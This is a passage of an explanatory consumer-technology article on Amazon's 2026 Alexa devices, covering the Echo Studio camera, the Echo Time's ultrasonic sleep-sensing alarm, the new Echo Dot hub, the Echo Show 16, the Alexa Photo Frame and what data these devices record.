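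The camera's view is also limited because, unlike some indoor cameras, the speaker has no motor to turn it towards another part of the room. Hüber notes that Amazon sells an optional stand that lets the owner tilt the speaker but not turn it. The stand costs €49.99, two and a half times what the camera adds to the speaker's German price. The camera may not see well in the dark, since Amazon advertises night vision for the Echo Show 16 but doesn't mention it in its launch announcement for the Studio.

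A separate camera can be aimed without moving the speaker. Amazon's Blink Mini, a small indoor camera, launched at $35 in 2020, so the built-in camera is not much of a bargain for someone who only wants to see the room. However, the built-in camera doesn't need a second plug or take up extra shelf space.

### Video calls through a Fire TV

The third use, video calls, was not ready at launch. On 28 October 2026, Amazon wrote that owners would "soon" be able to make them by pairing the speaker with compatible Fire TVs. A month later, Hüber still linked the calls to a software update, and as of 5 December there is no sign that Amazon has released it. Anyone who buys the speaker mainly for calls is relying on Amazon to add them at an unspecified date.

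In such a call, the speaker would film the people on the sofa and the television would show the people on the other end. Amazon has not explained which device would play the sound. If the television plays it, sending a copy of the sound to the speaker would help the software remove the caller's voice from what the microphones pick up, as it does with the speaker's own music. Otherwise, callers might hear themselves with a delay.

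Eye contact could be a problem too, because people on a call look at the screen and not at the camera. If the speaker is one metre to the side of the middle of the television and the sofa is three metres away, everyone on the sofa would seem to the other caller to be looking about 18 degrees to one side. With a webcam on top of the television, 40 centimetres above the middle of the screen, they would seem to be looking about eight degrees down. Placing the speaker directly under the screen would help, if it fits there.

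A large screen could still be clearly better than a phone that someone has to hold for grandparents who want to see a whole family at once. This is also the least contrived of the three uses, since people already make video calls. But nobody outside Amazon can judge the call quality until the update arrives.

### How good is the speaker?

Most of the $249.99 pays for a loudspeaker, which should sound the same as the 2025 model. Hüber found that little had changed, so laboratory results for the older version are a reasonable guide.

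At launch, TechRadar called the speaker "one for the audiophiles" and listed its components as a woofer for bass and three full-range drivers for the rest of the sound. Measurements support that description only in part. *Amazon Echo Studio 2025 Speaker Review* (2026), from the product-testing company RTINGS, found the sound fairly balanced from bass to treble. But bass drums and basslines lacked punch, a dip in the lower treble made voices slightly less clear, and the speaker did not get very loud. RTINGS rated it only "acceptable" for music.

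It also found that the speaker plays only in mono, mixing a recording's left and right channels into one. Both the first Echo Studio and the cheaper fourth-generation Echo could play stereo. Amazon promises "immersive spatial sound" with Dolby Atmos, a format that stores sounds along with their positions in a room. The speaker can accept an Atmos recording and spread its sound around, but buyers should not expect a single Studio to separate the instruments in an ordinary stereo recording.

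RTINGS measured a Bluetooth delay on both iPhones and Android phones that was long enough to put voices out of sync with lips in films. This result doesn't apply directly to the planned calls, because a Fire TV can connect to an Echo in other ways.

The microphones did much better, recognising commands very easily even in a noisy room, although RTINGS tested them with the ordinary Alexa because it could not install Alexa+. Users ask every visual question aloud, so good microphones should help with the camera features too.

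### Where should the speaker go?

Kerns's strongest objection is that people want a speaker where it sounds best, which may be a poor place for a camera. Amazon's launch photograph shows the Studio on top of a bookshelf, where a camera may have a good view of the room but holding up a cereal box to it could be awkward.

RTINGS measured consistent sound from the front to the sides of the speaker, so an owner can turn the Studio to improve the camera's view without losing much sound quality. Amazon says the speaker continuously adjusts its sound to the room, which should reduce the effect of a poor position but cannot remove it.

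A corner may suit both the sound and the camera. Nearby walls reinforce low notes, which could help a speaker with weak bass, though it may sound boomy. A camera with a 90-degree view could cover almost the whole room from a corner.

The bigger conflict is between the camera's uses, which call for different positions. To read a box, the camera needs to be within arm's reach of the person holding the box. To check on the room, it should be high up and far away, and for video calls it has to be next to the television, facing the sofa. A kitchen counter is convenient for reading a cereal box but useless for video calls, so most owners will probably position the device for one use and put up with a poor position for the others.

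## How does the Echo Time sense sleep, and does its alarm help?

The Echo Time is a bedside clock without a camera. It is a fabric-covered ball with a flat front, where a 3.2-inch round touchscreen shows one of several hundred clock faces. If the owner turns on sleep sensing, the clock uses ultrasound to sense their breathing and can sound the alarm early, when they seem to be sleeping lightly.

At night the screen dims and shows only the current time or the next alarm. Steele reports that it brightens again as the alarm approaches, and that the alarm tone starts quietly and gets louder each time the owner snoozes it, up to four times. A children's version adds parent-controlled sleep schedules and wind-down recordings from Calm, Headspace and Moshi.

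According to English-language coverage, the smart alarm wakes people "within 10 to 60 minutes" of the set time, which could mean before or after it. Schock (2026) writes in *Echo Time* that the window comes before the set time. Schock's site discloses that it uses AI to produce its articles, but this is the only reading that makes sense for someone who has to be up by a certain time. Owners can presumably choose a window of anywhere from 10 minutes to an hour. Anyone who has to wake at an exact time can switch the smart alarm off.

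### From a tone to a breath

The clock's sensing, which Steele attributes to Omnisense, resembles the ultrasonic motion detection in other Echo devices but has to pick up a much smaller movement. Generally, with this method, an inaudible tone bounces off the sleeper's chest or the duvet covering it, and software compares the returning wave with the one sent out.

Each breath changes the phase of the echo, the point in its cycle that the wave has reached when it arrives. Amazon's launch announcement doesn't give a frequency for the Echo Time, but at 20,000 hertz, for example, each wave would be about 17 millimetres long, because sound travels about 343 metres a second. If the chest moves five millimetres towards the clock, the sound's path shortens by ten millimetres, five each way. That is 58% of a wavelength, so the phase shifts by about 210 degrees out of a full cycle of 360. It shifts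 back when the sleeper breathes out.

Fifteen breaths a minute would produce a wave in the phase that repeats every four seconds. The software can count these waves to get the breathing rate, and compare their length and height to see how regular the breathing is. Rolling over produces a much larger and messier change, which the software can record as movement. Echoes from the wall and the wardrobe stay the same all night, so it can subtract them.

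Phase is more useful for detecting breathing than the change in pitch that reveals a person walking, because a chest rising five millimetres in two seconds raises a 20,000-hertz tone by only 0.3 hertz.

Few sleepers' chests move straight towards the clock as they breathe. If the chest moves at an angle of 60 degrees to the line between it and the clock, the sensor detects only half of the movement, and the phase shift falls to about 105 degrees, which is still easy to measure in a signal with little noise. A thick duvet makes breathing harder to measure because it reflects much of the ultrasound and may move less than the chest underneath. A fan or a curtain in a draught can also add movement to the signal.

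Ultrasound can pick up breathing. In *Contactless Sleep Apnea Detection on Smartphones* (2015), Nandakumar, Gollakota and Watson used an ordinary phone's loudspeaker and microphones, with sound between 18,000 and 20,000 hertz, to monitor 37 patients in a sleep laboratory. The phone's counts of interrupted breathing closely matched those from the laboratory's equipment. But the study tested how well the phone detected breathing, and the Echo Time also has to work out from breathing how deeply someone is asleep.

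### From breathing to a sleep stage

Sleep specialists divide sleep into light sleep, deep sleep and REM sleep, the stage with rapid eye movements and the most vivid dreams. They identify the stages with polysomnography, an overnight recording of brain waves, eye movements and muscle tension, and usually assign a stage to every 30 seconds of the recording. Consumer Reports points out that home sleep trackers infer sleep from things that typically go with it, mainly movement or the lack of it, rather than measuring it directly.

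Breathing also helps distinguish sleep stages because it tends to be slow and even in deep sleep and more irregular in REM sleep, when most muscles are nearly paralysed. Developers normally train a neural network to match patterns in the signal to sleep stages, using nights recorded with both the contactless sensor and polysomnography. These patterns are only tendencies, so someone lying still and breathing evenly could be in light sleep, in deep sleep, or awake.

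Amazon has not published a comparison of the Echo Time with polysomnography. The nearest evidence comes from devices that sense breathing and movement by radar. Toften and colleagues (2020), some of whom worked for the manufacturer, tested a Norwegian device called Somnofy on 71 nights of healthy people's sleep, in *Validation of sleep stage classification using non-contact radar technology and machine learning*. These are the shares of each state that it identified correctly:

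| State according to polysomnography | Correctly identified by Somnofy |
|---|---|
| Awake | 72% |
| Light sleep | 75% |
| Deep sleep | 74% |
| REM sleep | 78% |

When two specialists scored the same polysomnography recordings, their agreement on the sleep stages ranged from 83% to 96%. The radar device did worse than a second specialist but far better than guessing. Errors on deep sleep matter most for an alarm. The device mistook about a quarter of deep sleep for something else, and an alarm that mistakes deep sleep for light sleep will wake people during the stage it should avoid.

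Consumer sleep trackers vary widely in accuracy. In *Accuracy of 11 Wearable, Nearable, and Airable Consumer Sleep Trackers* (2023), Lee and colleagues compared watches, a ring, bedside devices and phone apps with polysomnography in 75 people in South Korea. They scored each product from 0 to 1, penalizing both missed and wrongly reported sleep stages, and the scores ranged from 0.26 to 0.69. Employees of the company behind the top-scoring app took part in the study, which is a reason for caution about the ranking but not about the range of scores. Amazon's earlier contactless bedside tracker, the Halo Rise, was among the better products, but it used radar. The Echo Time uses ultrasound, and whether it does as well is unknown.

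### Two people in a bed

Sleep laboratories normally record one person per bed, so good results there may not apply to couples. A bedside sensor receives echoes from both people and has to select which person's breathing to track.

Distance is the most useful clue for telling two sleepers apart. If one is 60 centimetres from the clock and the other 140, the second echo travels 1.6 metres further and arrates almost five milliseconds later. Software can measure that delay using a tone that sweeps quickly through a range of frequencies, but not using a steady tone, which has no beginning to time. With a sweep 2,000 hertz wide, it can distinguish reflections about nine centimetres apart, which is enough for two people lying side by side but not for two people curled up together.

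Breathing rates help less, because the software needs about 30 seconds of steady breathing from both sleepers to distinguish 14 breaths a minute from 16, and two people may breathe at the same rate. Movement is the hardest part, because when one person turns over, the mattress can move the other. The clock would then detect that its owner had moved and might wrongly classify this as light sleep.

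The Halo Rise dealt with this by tracking only the person closest to it, as Stuff reported. The Echo Time's ultrasound also measures proximity, according to Steele, so it may do the same. It could then track the wrong person if a partner leans over, a child climbs in at five in the morning, or the owner gets up first and leaves someone else nearest. Even when the sensing works, the alarm's sound wakes both people but takes only one person's sleep stage into account.

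### Is it better to wake from light sleep?

The smart alarm is meant to reduce sleep inertia, the grogginess and slow thinking that follow waking. There is good evidence that the stage of sleep a person wakes from can affect how groggy they feel. In their review *Sleep inertia*, Tassi and Muzet (2000) concluded that people woken abruptly from deep sleep are groggier than those woken from light sleep, and that REM sleep falls in between. They also found that the effect rarely lasts more than 30 minutes unless the person is seriously short of sleep.

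But many of the experiments behind this conclusion involved waking people from naps or in the middle of the night, when deep sleep is common. Most deep sleep comes in the first few hours of a full night. Towards the end, people mainly alternate between light and REM sleep, so an ordinary alarm at 7:00 would seldom interrupt deep sleep anyway.

In *Time course of sleep inertia dissipation in human performance and alertness*, Jewett and colleagues (1999) studied something closer to an ordinary morning, testing people repeatedly over the four hours after a full eight hours in bed. Most of them had woken from light or REM sleep, and the stage made no difference to how groggy they were or how quickly they recovered. Recovery was fast at first, then slowed, and took two to four hours to level off, compared with Tassi and Muzet's 30 minutes. The estimates differ partly because researchers use different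 tests and different thresholds for impairment. By either estimate, a well-rested person who already wakes from light or REM sleep has little to gain from a smart alarm.

With an alarm set for 7:00 and a 30-minute window, the clock can wake its owner as early as 6:30, a loss of up to half an hour of sleep. Over five working days, the owner could lose up to two and a half hours, or up to five with a 60-minute window. The loss could often be close to the maximum because light sleep takes up roughly half the night. On about half of all mornings, an alarm that went off at the first sign of light sleep would go off as soon as the window opened.

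Suppose a well-rested owner would be in deep sleep at 7:00 on five mornings out of 100. The smart alarm could prevent an awakening from deep sleep on those five mornings at most. On the other 95, waking early would mean losing sleep for a small benefit at best, such as not being woken from REM sleep. Even on the five mornings, the owner might lose half an hour of sleep to reduce grogginess that usually fades in about half an hour.

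The case for a smart alarm is stronger for people who sleep too little. The brain makes up for lost sleep with more deep sleep, which can still be going on when a short night ends. These people are therefore more likely to be in deep sleep when the alarm rings, and they feel worse if it wakes them then. But they are also the people for whom losing another half hour of sleep would be most harmful. Going to bed 30 minutes earlier would help them more than waking at a better moment.

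A short window is a sensible compromise. With a ten-minute window, the owner risks losing little sleep and still has some chance of not being woken from deep sleep. That chance is smaller than with a longer window, because a period of deep sleep can easily last more than ten minutes.

The Echo Time's light may help as much as its ultrasound sensing. *Effects of artificial dawn on sleep inertia, skin temperature, and the awakening cortisol response* (van de Werken et al., 2010) found that 16 people who had trouble waking up felt less groggy after a lamp gradually brightened over their last 30 minutes of sleep. A gradually brightening light needs no sleep sensing and doesn't make anyone get up earlier. However, the experiment used a bedside lamp. The Echo Time's 3.2-inch screen gives off much less light, and even less reaches the sleeper if the screen faces away from the pillow.

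### What the first reviewers found

Sleep sensing was one reason the November 2026 reviews of the Echo Time were less enthusiastic than Amazon's devices chief, Panos Panay, who calls it the "smartest clock in the world" in TechRadar's *Amazon’s new Echo Time wants to be the smartest thing*.

In *Amazon Echo Time im Test* (26 November), Hüber liked the screen and the range of functions but was not convinced by the sleep sensing or the sound. The sensing works entirely in the background, and owners cannot see data about their sleep stages or breathing. According to one of the review's headings, the sleep detection rarely intervenes, which suggests that the alarm mostly rang at the set time.

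Given that finding, the Echo Time must either wait for a stronger signal, such as light sleep together with movement, or miss much of the light sleep that occurs, because a clock that rang at the first sign of light sleep would go off early on most mornings. Either way, the owner loses less sleep than the 30-minute calculation allows, but gets an ordinary alarm most of the time. One reviewer's experience isn't enough to show which explanation is right, and the clock may behave differently with another sleeper, mattress or nightstand.

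Owners can't easily find out either. An alarm before 7:00 shows that the smart feature triggered it, but without a record of the night, they can't tell whether the clock identified their sleep stage correctly. Feeling fresh is weak evidence, because people also feel fresher after a longer night or when they expect the alarm to work. A better home test would be to switch the smart alarm on and off in random order for several weeks and rate grogginess each morning, ideally with someone else changing the setting.

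de Looper (2026), in *Amazon Echo Time Review*, treats the product mainly as a clock with Alexa. He describes it as a kind of successor to the Echo Spot, Amazon's earlier bedside clock, with more features and a higher price. He found the screen crisp and bright enough in the daytime, but would have liked an OLED panel, a type that can switch off individual pixels and so show true black in a dark bedroom. The Echo Time is also about five inches wide, against 3.9 for the Echo Dot, which may be too much for a crowded nightstand.

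The two reviewers agree that the price is high. Hüber still considered the clock worth a look in the Black Friday sale, when Amazon cut it from €214.99 to about €105. That is little more than the Echo Spot's original price of €95, so buyers can treat the sleep sensing as an extra. They would have to value it much more to justify paying full price. A stand for another €39.99 lets the owner turn and tilt the clock, which could help point it at the right person.

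### What SleepMark covers

The National Sleep Foundation, an American non-profit, has given the Echo Time's sleep features its SleepMark designation. Steele reports Amazon's explanation that the clock's "science-backed wind-down and wake-up features" received it for meeting evidence-based standards of sleep health.

SleepMark describes the kind of features the clock has. A clock can follow good sleep advice, with a dim screen at night, a regular schedule and a gentle alarm, even if nobody has measured how well its ultrasound works. Amazon doesn't mention a comparison with polysomnography, an error rate or a trial in which owners woke up less groggy in its explanation. SleepMark is therefore not proof that the clock can recognise light sleep. It also doesn't make the clock a medical device, and someone who suspects a breathing disorder needs a proper sleep test.

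### The Halo Rise

Amazon has sold most of this idea before in the Halo Rise, a bedside lamp and clock announced in September 2022. It cost $140, according to Engadget's *Amazon Halo Rise review*, which is $60 less than the Echo Time. The Halo Rise estimated sleep from breathing and movement, without touching the sleeper. GeekWire described a smart alarm that, like the Echo Time's, chose a good moment within a set window to wake the sleeper.

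The Halo Rise used low-power radio waves, which pass through a duvet much better than ultrasound does, so it could detect the chest's movement more directly. However, Tom's Guide's *Amazon Halo Rise review* listed as a drawback that the bedside table had to be as high as the bed. The Halo Rise also had no built-in Alexa speaker, so it needed a separate Echo for voice control. The Echo Time combines the two devices and already has the loudspeaker and microphones that ultrasonic sensing needs. That may be why Amazon changed the method, though it has not given a reason.

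The larger difference is that the Echo Time does not show owners its sleep estimates. The Halo Rise gave each night a sleep score, and it also measured light, humidity and temperature so that people could look for causes of a bad night. Vin Gupta, Amazon's chief medical officer for devices, promoted it in Amazon's launch article as a source of "rigorous" information that could help people sleep better. Echo Time owners are spared the worry of a poor score, but they also lose the information that the Halo Rise could give them about their sleep, and are left with only the alarm.

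ZDNET's *Amazon Halo Rise review* calls the Halo Rise a lovable alarm clock but advises against buying it, because Amazon discontinued the whole Halo line from 31 July 2023, less than a year after the Halo Rise launched. The devices and their app then stopped working, and Amazon refunded recent buyers. The Echo Time, like the Echo Studio with its camera, would still have its other uses if Amazon dropped the sleep sensing.

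## What is new in the Echo Dot, the Echo Show 16 and the Alexa Photo Frame?

The new Echo Dot is a small fabric-covered ball that looks almost the same as the 2022 model. McNeal (2026) notes in *Amazon upgrades Echo Dot with a built-in smart home hub* that the light strip that shows when Alexa is listening, which used to run around the base, is now a short arc at the front. The new model adds a smart home hub, a fourth microphone, the AZ3 chip and more bass. Amazon says the new chip makes Alexa+ respond faster. In *Amazon Echo Dot (6th Gen) Review*, de Looper (2026) found the response times adequate but not especially quick.

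The children's version has the same hardware in an octopus or penguin design. It costs $10 more and includes a year of Amazon Kids+, a subscription with audiobooks, podcasts and ad-free music for children.

### From a motion sensor to a lamp

The new Echo Dot has a built-in smart home hub that, according to Hüber, supports Zigbee, Thread and Matter. Wi-Fi would quickly drain the small battery in a motion sensor, so many sensors use low-power radios, as do many bulbs. An ordinary router can't receive their signals, so a hub connects them to the rest of the home. Owners of a regular Echo Dot used to need a separate hub, because Amazon built hubs only into larger Echo models and, in 2025, the Dot Max.

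Zigbee and Thread are both low-power radio networks in which mains-powered devices relay messages for devices further away. Zigbee is older and has its own set of commands, such as "on" or "dim to 40%". Thread gives each device an internet address, much as Wi-Fi does, but has no commands for lamps or locks. Those usually come from Matter, a common set of commands that Amazon, Apple, Google and others agreed on. Matter also works over Wi-Fi.

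Suppose a hallway has a new motion sensor that uses Matter over Thread, and an older Zigbee lamp. When someone walks in at night, the sensor detects a warm body moving, turns on its radio for a few milliseconds and sends a Matter message that the hallway is occupied. If the Dot is too far away, a Thread plug halfway along the hall can relay the message.

The Dot acts as a "Thread border router", which passes data between the Thread network and the home's Wi-Fi. Alexa then checks the message against the owner's routines and finds one that turns on the lamp when someone enters the hallway after sunset. The lamp doesn't support Matter, so the hub sends it a Zigbee "on" command. As with voice commands, Amazon hasn't confirmed whether this works without an internet connection.

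A home in which every lamp and plug uses Wi-Fi gains little from the new radios. One hub can serve many devices, so someone who buys a Dot for each of four rooms pays for three hubs they may not need. The extra hubs can provide backup, because several border routers can share a Thread network and the others can take over if one loses power.

### The eero extender

Eero is Amazon's brand of Wi-Fi routers. Several eero units can form a single network that covers a large home, and the Dot can join that network and relay the signal from the nearest unit. Amazon says this extends coverage by up to 1,000 square feet (about 93 square metres), the area of a circle that reaches 5.4 metres from the speaker.

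The extender works only with eero because the units have to share a password, coordinate their radio channels and manage which unit each phone uses, and router makers generally have their own methods for this. With another brand of router, the Dot can use the Wi-Fi but can't extend it.

McNeal includes the extender among the upgrades, but de Looper points out that the previous Dot already had one. CNN Underscored tested the extender in the 2022 Echo Dot with Clock and found no gain in speed. It slowed the network down until the reviewer moved the devices and removed another eero unit. One common reason is that a unit that receives and resends data on the same channel can't do both at once, which roughly halves the top speed. The reviewer still thought the extender could help the signal reach a smart lock or an outdoor camera. Coverage matters much more than speed for a lock because it needs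 very little data.

### What does 50% more bass sound like?

Amazon claims that the new Dot has 50% more bass than its predecessor but doesn't say how it measured this. The increase would be about 3.5 decibels if Amazon means sound pressure, or about 1.8 decibels if it means acoustic power. A midrange sound has to be about ten decibels stronger to seem twice as loud, though a somewhat smaller increase is enough for low notes. Most people would probably notice the difference if they switched between the two speakers, but it would not be dramatic.

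The first tests fit that estimate, since a small gain could explain both results. Hüber found that the sound changed little, while de Looper thought the Dot sounded better but asked whether the improvements justified the price.

A speaker this small can produce only limited bass. To play a note one octave lower at the same volume, the cone has to move four times as far, and a small cone soon reaches its limit. In *Amazon*, his launch-day report on the two speakers, Hüber describes a single full-range driver, which has to produce both bass and high notes.

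### Old Dot, new Dot or Dot Max?

The Dot Max is still on sale, but de Looper listed it at $119.99 in November 2026, $20 more than at launch. Amazon had also raised the price of the 2022 Dot.

| | Echo Dot (2022) | Echo Dot (2026) | Echo Dot Max (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US list price in November 2026 | $79.99 (earlier $49.99) | $99.99 | $119.99 (earlier $99.99) |
| Smart home hub | no | yes | yes |
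| eero extender | yes | yes | yes |
| Bass compared with the 2022 Dot, according to Amazon | – | 50% more | "nearly 3x" |

The figure for the Max comes from Dell's online product description. If Amazon measured both speakers the same way, the Max has nearly twice as much bass as the new Dot. This is plausible because the Max has a 2.5-inch woofer for bass and a separate 0.8-inch tweeter for high notes, according to Tom's Guide's *Amazon Echo Dot Max review*.

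Even so, the Max is not a powerful speaker. RTINGS, in its *Amazon Echo Dot Max Speaker Review* (2026), rated it acceptable for music but found that it can't produce much thump or rumble. Carr (2026), reviewing it for the audio site SoundGuys, recommended it and noted that it plays louder than the standard Dot, though only in mono.

The new Dot has the same hub and extender as the Max, so the extra $20 for the Max mainly buys better sound. That seems worth it for a living room, but less so for a bathroom or hallway. The new Dot costs twice the 2022 Dot's old price, but only $20 more than its current list price, and a separate hub would usually cost more than that.

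Drawing on a test by the German site Techbook, Schock (2026) concludes in *Echo Dot 2026* that upgrading is hardly worthwhile for people who use their 2022 Dot only as a speaker. That is sensible advice, because the hub is the only major addition and those owners wouldn't use it.

### A 16-inch screen for the kitchen

The Echo Show 16 is a family screen for a wall or counter. Its home screen can show a family organiser, smart home controls or photos. Rao reports that it has eight small woofers and two tweeters, and that buyers choose between a wall mount and an adjustable stand when they order.

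The display has Fire TV built in, so owners can use streaming apps without connecting another device, and it comes with a voice remote. It is poor value as a television, because $500 would buy a 50-inch set with about ten times the screen area. It makes more sense in a kitchen, where a television may not fit and the family would also use the calendar and the camera.

The anti-glare version costs $70 more. Amazon calls the coating "Nanomatte" and also uses it on one of its new tablets. The matte surface scatters light, so a lamp or window appears as a faint haze rather than the sharp, bright reflection seen on a glossy screen. This can also make black areas look slightly grey. The coating is most likely to be worth the extra money on a wall opposite a window.

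Amazon says the 13-megapixel camera has the widest view of any Echo Show. It can recognise a family member's face from up to 17 feet (5.2 metres) away and show that person's calendar on the screen. This is difficult for a wide-angle camera. If the view were 120 degrees wide, the picture would cover 18 metres at that distance, and a face would be only about 35 pixels across. That might be enough to tell apart four people in a household who have registered their faces, but poor light or a turned head would make it harder.

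For its night vision, the camera probably lights the room with infrared, which people can't see, and produces a black-and-white picture.

### The larger screens before it

Amazon's largest smart display is the Echo Show 21 of 2024, not the Show 16, as TWiT.tv says. Its 21-inch screen has about two thirds more area than the Show 16's, but the Show 16 costs more. According to techyes' *Amazon echo show 21 smart display price specs release date* (2024), the Show 21 launched at $399.99 and the second Echo Show 15 at $299.99.

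The Echo Show 16 most closely resembles the Echo Show 15. Digital Trends described the first Show 15 as a kind of digital bulletin board for the wall, with a 15.6-inch full HD screen and a stand sold separately. When Amazon announced the Show 21, it said Show 15 owners had asked for better sound and a larger screen. The Show 16 has more speakers than the Show 15 but is only slightly larger.

*Amazon Unleashes Five Alexa Devices Including A Camera-Equipped Echo* (Leong, 2026) reports that the Echo Show 16 has roughly 10% more viewing area than the Show 15. Going from 15.6 to 16 inches would add only 5% if the screen kept the same shape. A slightly taller 16:10 screen would add about 11%, so Amazon may have changed the proportions.

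The Show 16's picture should look sharper up close than the Show 21's, because its full HD screen fits roughly the same number of pixels into a smaller area, at about 140 pixels per inch compared with about 105. Someone with normal eyesight stops seeing individual pixels at about 60 centimetres from the Show 16 and 85 from the Show 21, so the difference matters for reading a recipe but not for watching a film across the room.

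TWiT.tv also reports that the new display is 40% thinner than the previous model and has an aluminium case. The main reasons to pay $200 more than the Show 15's launch price are therefore the design, the sound and the camera. Reviewers can't judge whether these improvements justify the higher price until Amazon ships the display.

### A 3D map of the home

The Show 16 works with Alexa Home Map, which covers the house and garden. Owners can zoom into a room, switch floors or show only one type of device. They can tap a lamp to turn it off, a speaker to lower the volume, or a camera to open its live picture (Schock, 2026, *Alexa Home Map*). Locks and thermostats also appear on the map. The map shows lamps in their actual colour and brightness, and its sky changes with the time of day and the weather forecast.

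Amazon has not confirmed how owners will make the new map, but the process will probably resemble that of its predecessor, Map View. Amazon's *What Is Map View?* explains that the owner scans each room with a phone, and software turns the camera and sensor data into a floor plan. CE Pro's *Amazon’s Map View Allows Homeowners to Better See* lists the iPhone 12 Pro and later Pro models among the phones supported at launch. These models all have lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing how long laser light takes to reach a surface and return (about 20 nanoseconds for a wall three metres away). Software can use thousands of these measurements to find the flat surfaces and work out where the walls meet.

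To make the rooms fit together, Amazon's *How to Set Up Map View* tells owners to finish one room before starting another and to begin the next scan in the doorway between them. The doorway gives the software a point common to both scans. Starting in a different doorway could put the new room in the wrong place. Owners then add their devices to the map, since a bulb can't detect its own location. If someone moves a lamp to another room, they presumably have to move it on the map too.

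Map View could already control lights, temperature and speaker volume, show live video and check door locks. The new version is in 3D and includes the outdoor area. According to Guyot (2026), in *Votre maison modélisée en 3D*, it also adds 24 hours of activity from compatible Ring cameras. Guyot reports that people with an existing floor plan will have to start again, perhaps because a flat plan lacks the heights that a 3D model needs.

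A map is most useful in a home with many similar devices, where the owner may not remember whether a lamp is called "hall two" or "landing". With one lamp per room, saying "turn off the kitchen light" is quicker. Amazon has promised a preview in 2026 through an iPhone app and the Ring and Alexa apps, but has not set a date.

### How the photo frame chooses pictures

The Alexa Photo Frame is simpler than an Echo Show. It has no camera and can't play video, and it gets all its pictures from Amazon Photos over Wi-Fi. People who keep their pictures in Google Photos have to copy them to Amazon Photos first.

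de Looper (2026), in *Alexa Photo Frame Review*, gives Amazon's explanation of how Alexa+ selects pictures. It considers faces, smiles, lighting and the season, and it leaves out screenshots and receipts. Owners can feature particular people or albums, and the frame automatically adds new pictures of those people or from those albums. They can also attach voice notes to pictures or ask for something specific. PetaPixel's *Amazon Photos Redesign Adds Memory Feed, AI Search, and Alexa Controls* (2026) gives "show me photos from my trip to Hawaii" as an example of a request that already worked on Echo Show and Fire TV screens.

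Amazon has not published the selection method, but similar systems usually work in two stages. Software first analyses each picture in the library and labels it with details such as "beach", the people in it and the date. A second program removes unsuitable pictures, scores the rest and picks from those with high scores, varying the selection so that the same pictures don't keep coming back.

The date normally comes from data that the camera saves with the picture. This lets the frame show snow in January or a photograph taken on the same day five years ago. The file for a scanned print may contain only the date of the scan, so the frame could date a 1985 family holiday photo to March 2014.

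Screenshots are easy to detect because they often have the same dimensions as a phone's screen and lack camera data such as the exposure time. A photograph of a receipt does have camera data, so the software has to recognise the narrow strip of paper with its columns of numbers.

Suppose a library has 17,000 real photographs and 3,000 screenshots and receipts, and the filter correctly sorts 99% of each. About 30 unwanted pictures would remain. A frame that displayed a random picture every minute for 12 hours a day would show one or two of them daily. The filter would also hide 170 real photographs, which is harder to notice because they would never appear on the frame.

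Amazon already sells a similar filter for its Echo Show displays as a subscription, *Photo Gallery Unlimited with Alexa+*, which also leaves out pictures of whiteboards and puts related upright photos side by side. Pairing is especially useful on the new frame, which works only in landscape format. On a 16:10 screen, a typical upright phone photo fills less than half of the width, while two fill 94% of it.

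### What could "sentiment" mean?

TWiT.tv lists "sentiment" among the things that Alexa+ considers. This term may refer to the smiles in Amazon's own list. A neural network can estimate the probability that each face is smiling, and the software can then prefer group pictures in which everyone is smiling.

Another method would work even for pictures without faces. Some image models convert pictures and phrases into lists of numbers, so that a picture and a phrase that describes it get similar lists. The software could compare each picture with a phrase such as "a happy family celebration", and a picture of a birthday cake would score well even with nobody in it. The software could also look for cheerful words in the voice notes that people attach.

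The closest thing to an official explanation is Amazon's help page for Amazon Photos. According to the page, the service can label pictures with words such as "happy" and "smiles", and it uses these labels to choose pictures for automatic collections such as "Best of year". For collections about particular people, it groups similar faces and also uses people's approximate age and gender. The page covers Amazon Photos in general, so the frame may use the same labels or a newer method. Amazon doesn't disclose how much a smile counts compared with other factors, such as good lighting.

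All of these methods estimate the mood a picture shows, which can be very different from how its owner feels about it. In Tom's Guide's *The Amazon Alexa Photo Frame made me cry*, one of the first pictures the reviewer saw was of his father, who had died 16 years earlier, feeding a squirrel. Next to it was another picture of a squirrel, on a screen door. The software had probably matched the animals, and it had no data on what the first picture meant to him. He was glad to see the picture of his father again after several years, but someone recently bereaved or divorced might not be glad to see a picture like that.

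### Compared with an Aura frame

Tom's Guide praised the frame for finding old photographs and called it one of the best its reviewer had used. De Looper found the selection of pictures "genuinely impressive", but considered the frame far more restrictive than its closest competitors. He warned that a single unflattering picture shown in front of guests could greatly reduce trust in the automatic selection.

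Aura is an established maker of digital frames. Its Carver Mat costs $179, $21 less than Amazon's cheapest version. It has a similar white border around the picture and, like Amazon's frame, works only in landscape format. The Aura Aspen costs $230, the same as Amazon's wooden versions, and can also be used upright. Both reviews criticised the resolution of Amazon's screen, which Tom's Guide found lower than that of frames at a similar price.

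Amazon's frame also has no memory card slot or USB port, and Amazon doesn't state how many pictures it can store, so an internet outage may limit what it can show. It best suits people who already have thousands of pictures in Amazon Photos and don't want to sort them. The Carver Mat is the better buy for someone who would choose 50 favourites by hand, since automatic selection would add little.

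## What do these devices record, and what can their owners control?

Amazon keeps Alexa voice recordings until the user deletes them, unless the user chooses a shorter period in the settings. Separate rules cover camera images, signals that someone is in the room, and the models Amazon makes of people's voices and faces. The table draws on Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*, which predate the October devices, so its camera rows describe earlier Echo models.

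| Data | What leaves the home | How long Amazon keeps it | How to stop or delete it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken requests | the recording | until the owner deletes it, or for a period the owner sets | Alexa Privacy settings, microphone button |
| Voice ID (a model of one person's voice) | recordings, from which Amazon builds a model in the cloud | until 18 months pass without a match | Alexa app |
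| Pictures for visual questions | images | not stated | turn the camera off |
| Live view | video, during the session | not stated | turn the camera off |
| Visual ID (a numerical description of one face) | a signal that Alexa has recognised the person; where Amazon stores the description is not stated | until 18 months pass without a match | device settings or Alexa app |
| Presence | a signal that someone is nearby | not stated | device settings, microphone button |

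### Voice recordings and transcripts

When a speaker detects the wake word, it uploads the request and a fraction of a second of sound from just before it. Amazon's servers then transcribe the request. According to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*, owners can have Amazon delete the recording and transcript automatically 3 or 18 months after the last request in a conversation. If they choose not to save recordings, Amazon deletes the audio once it has processed the request, but keeps the transcript for 30 days and may use it to improve its services.

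For many requests, the transcript is more sensitive than the audio. A question about the symptoms of an illness is just as revealing in writing. Deleting the audio mainly removes the sound of the person's voice and any background sounds. Voice ID, which lets Alexa recognise who is speaking, also stops working without saved recordings.

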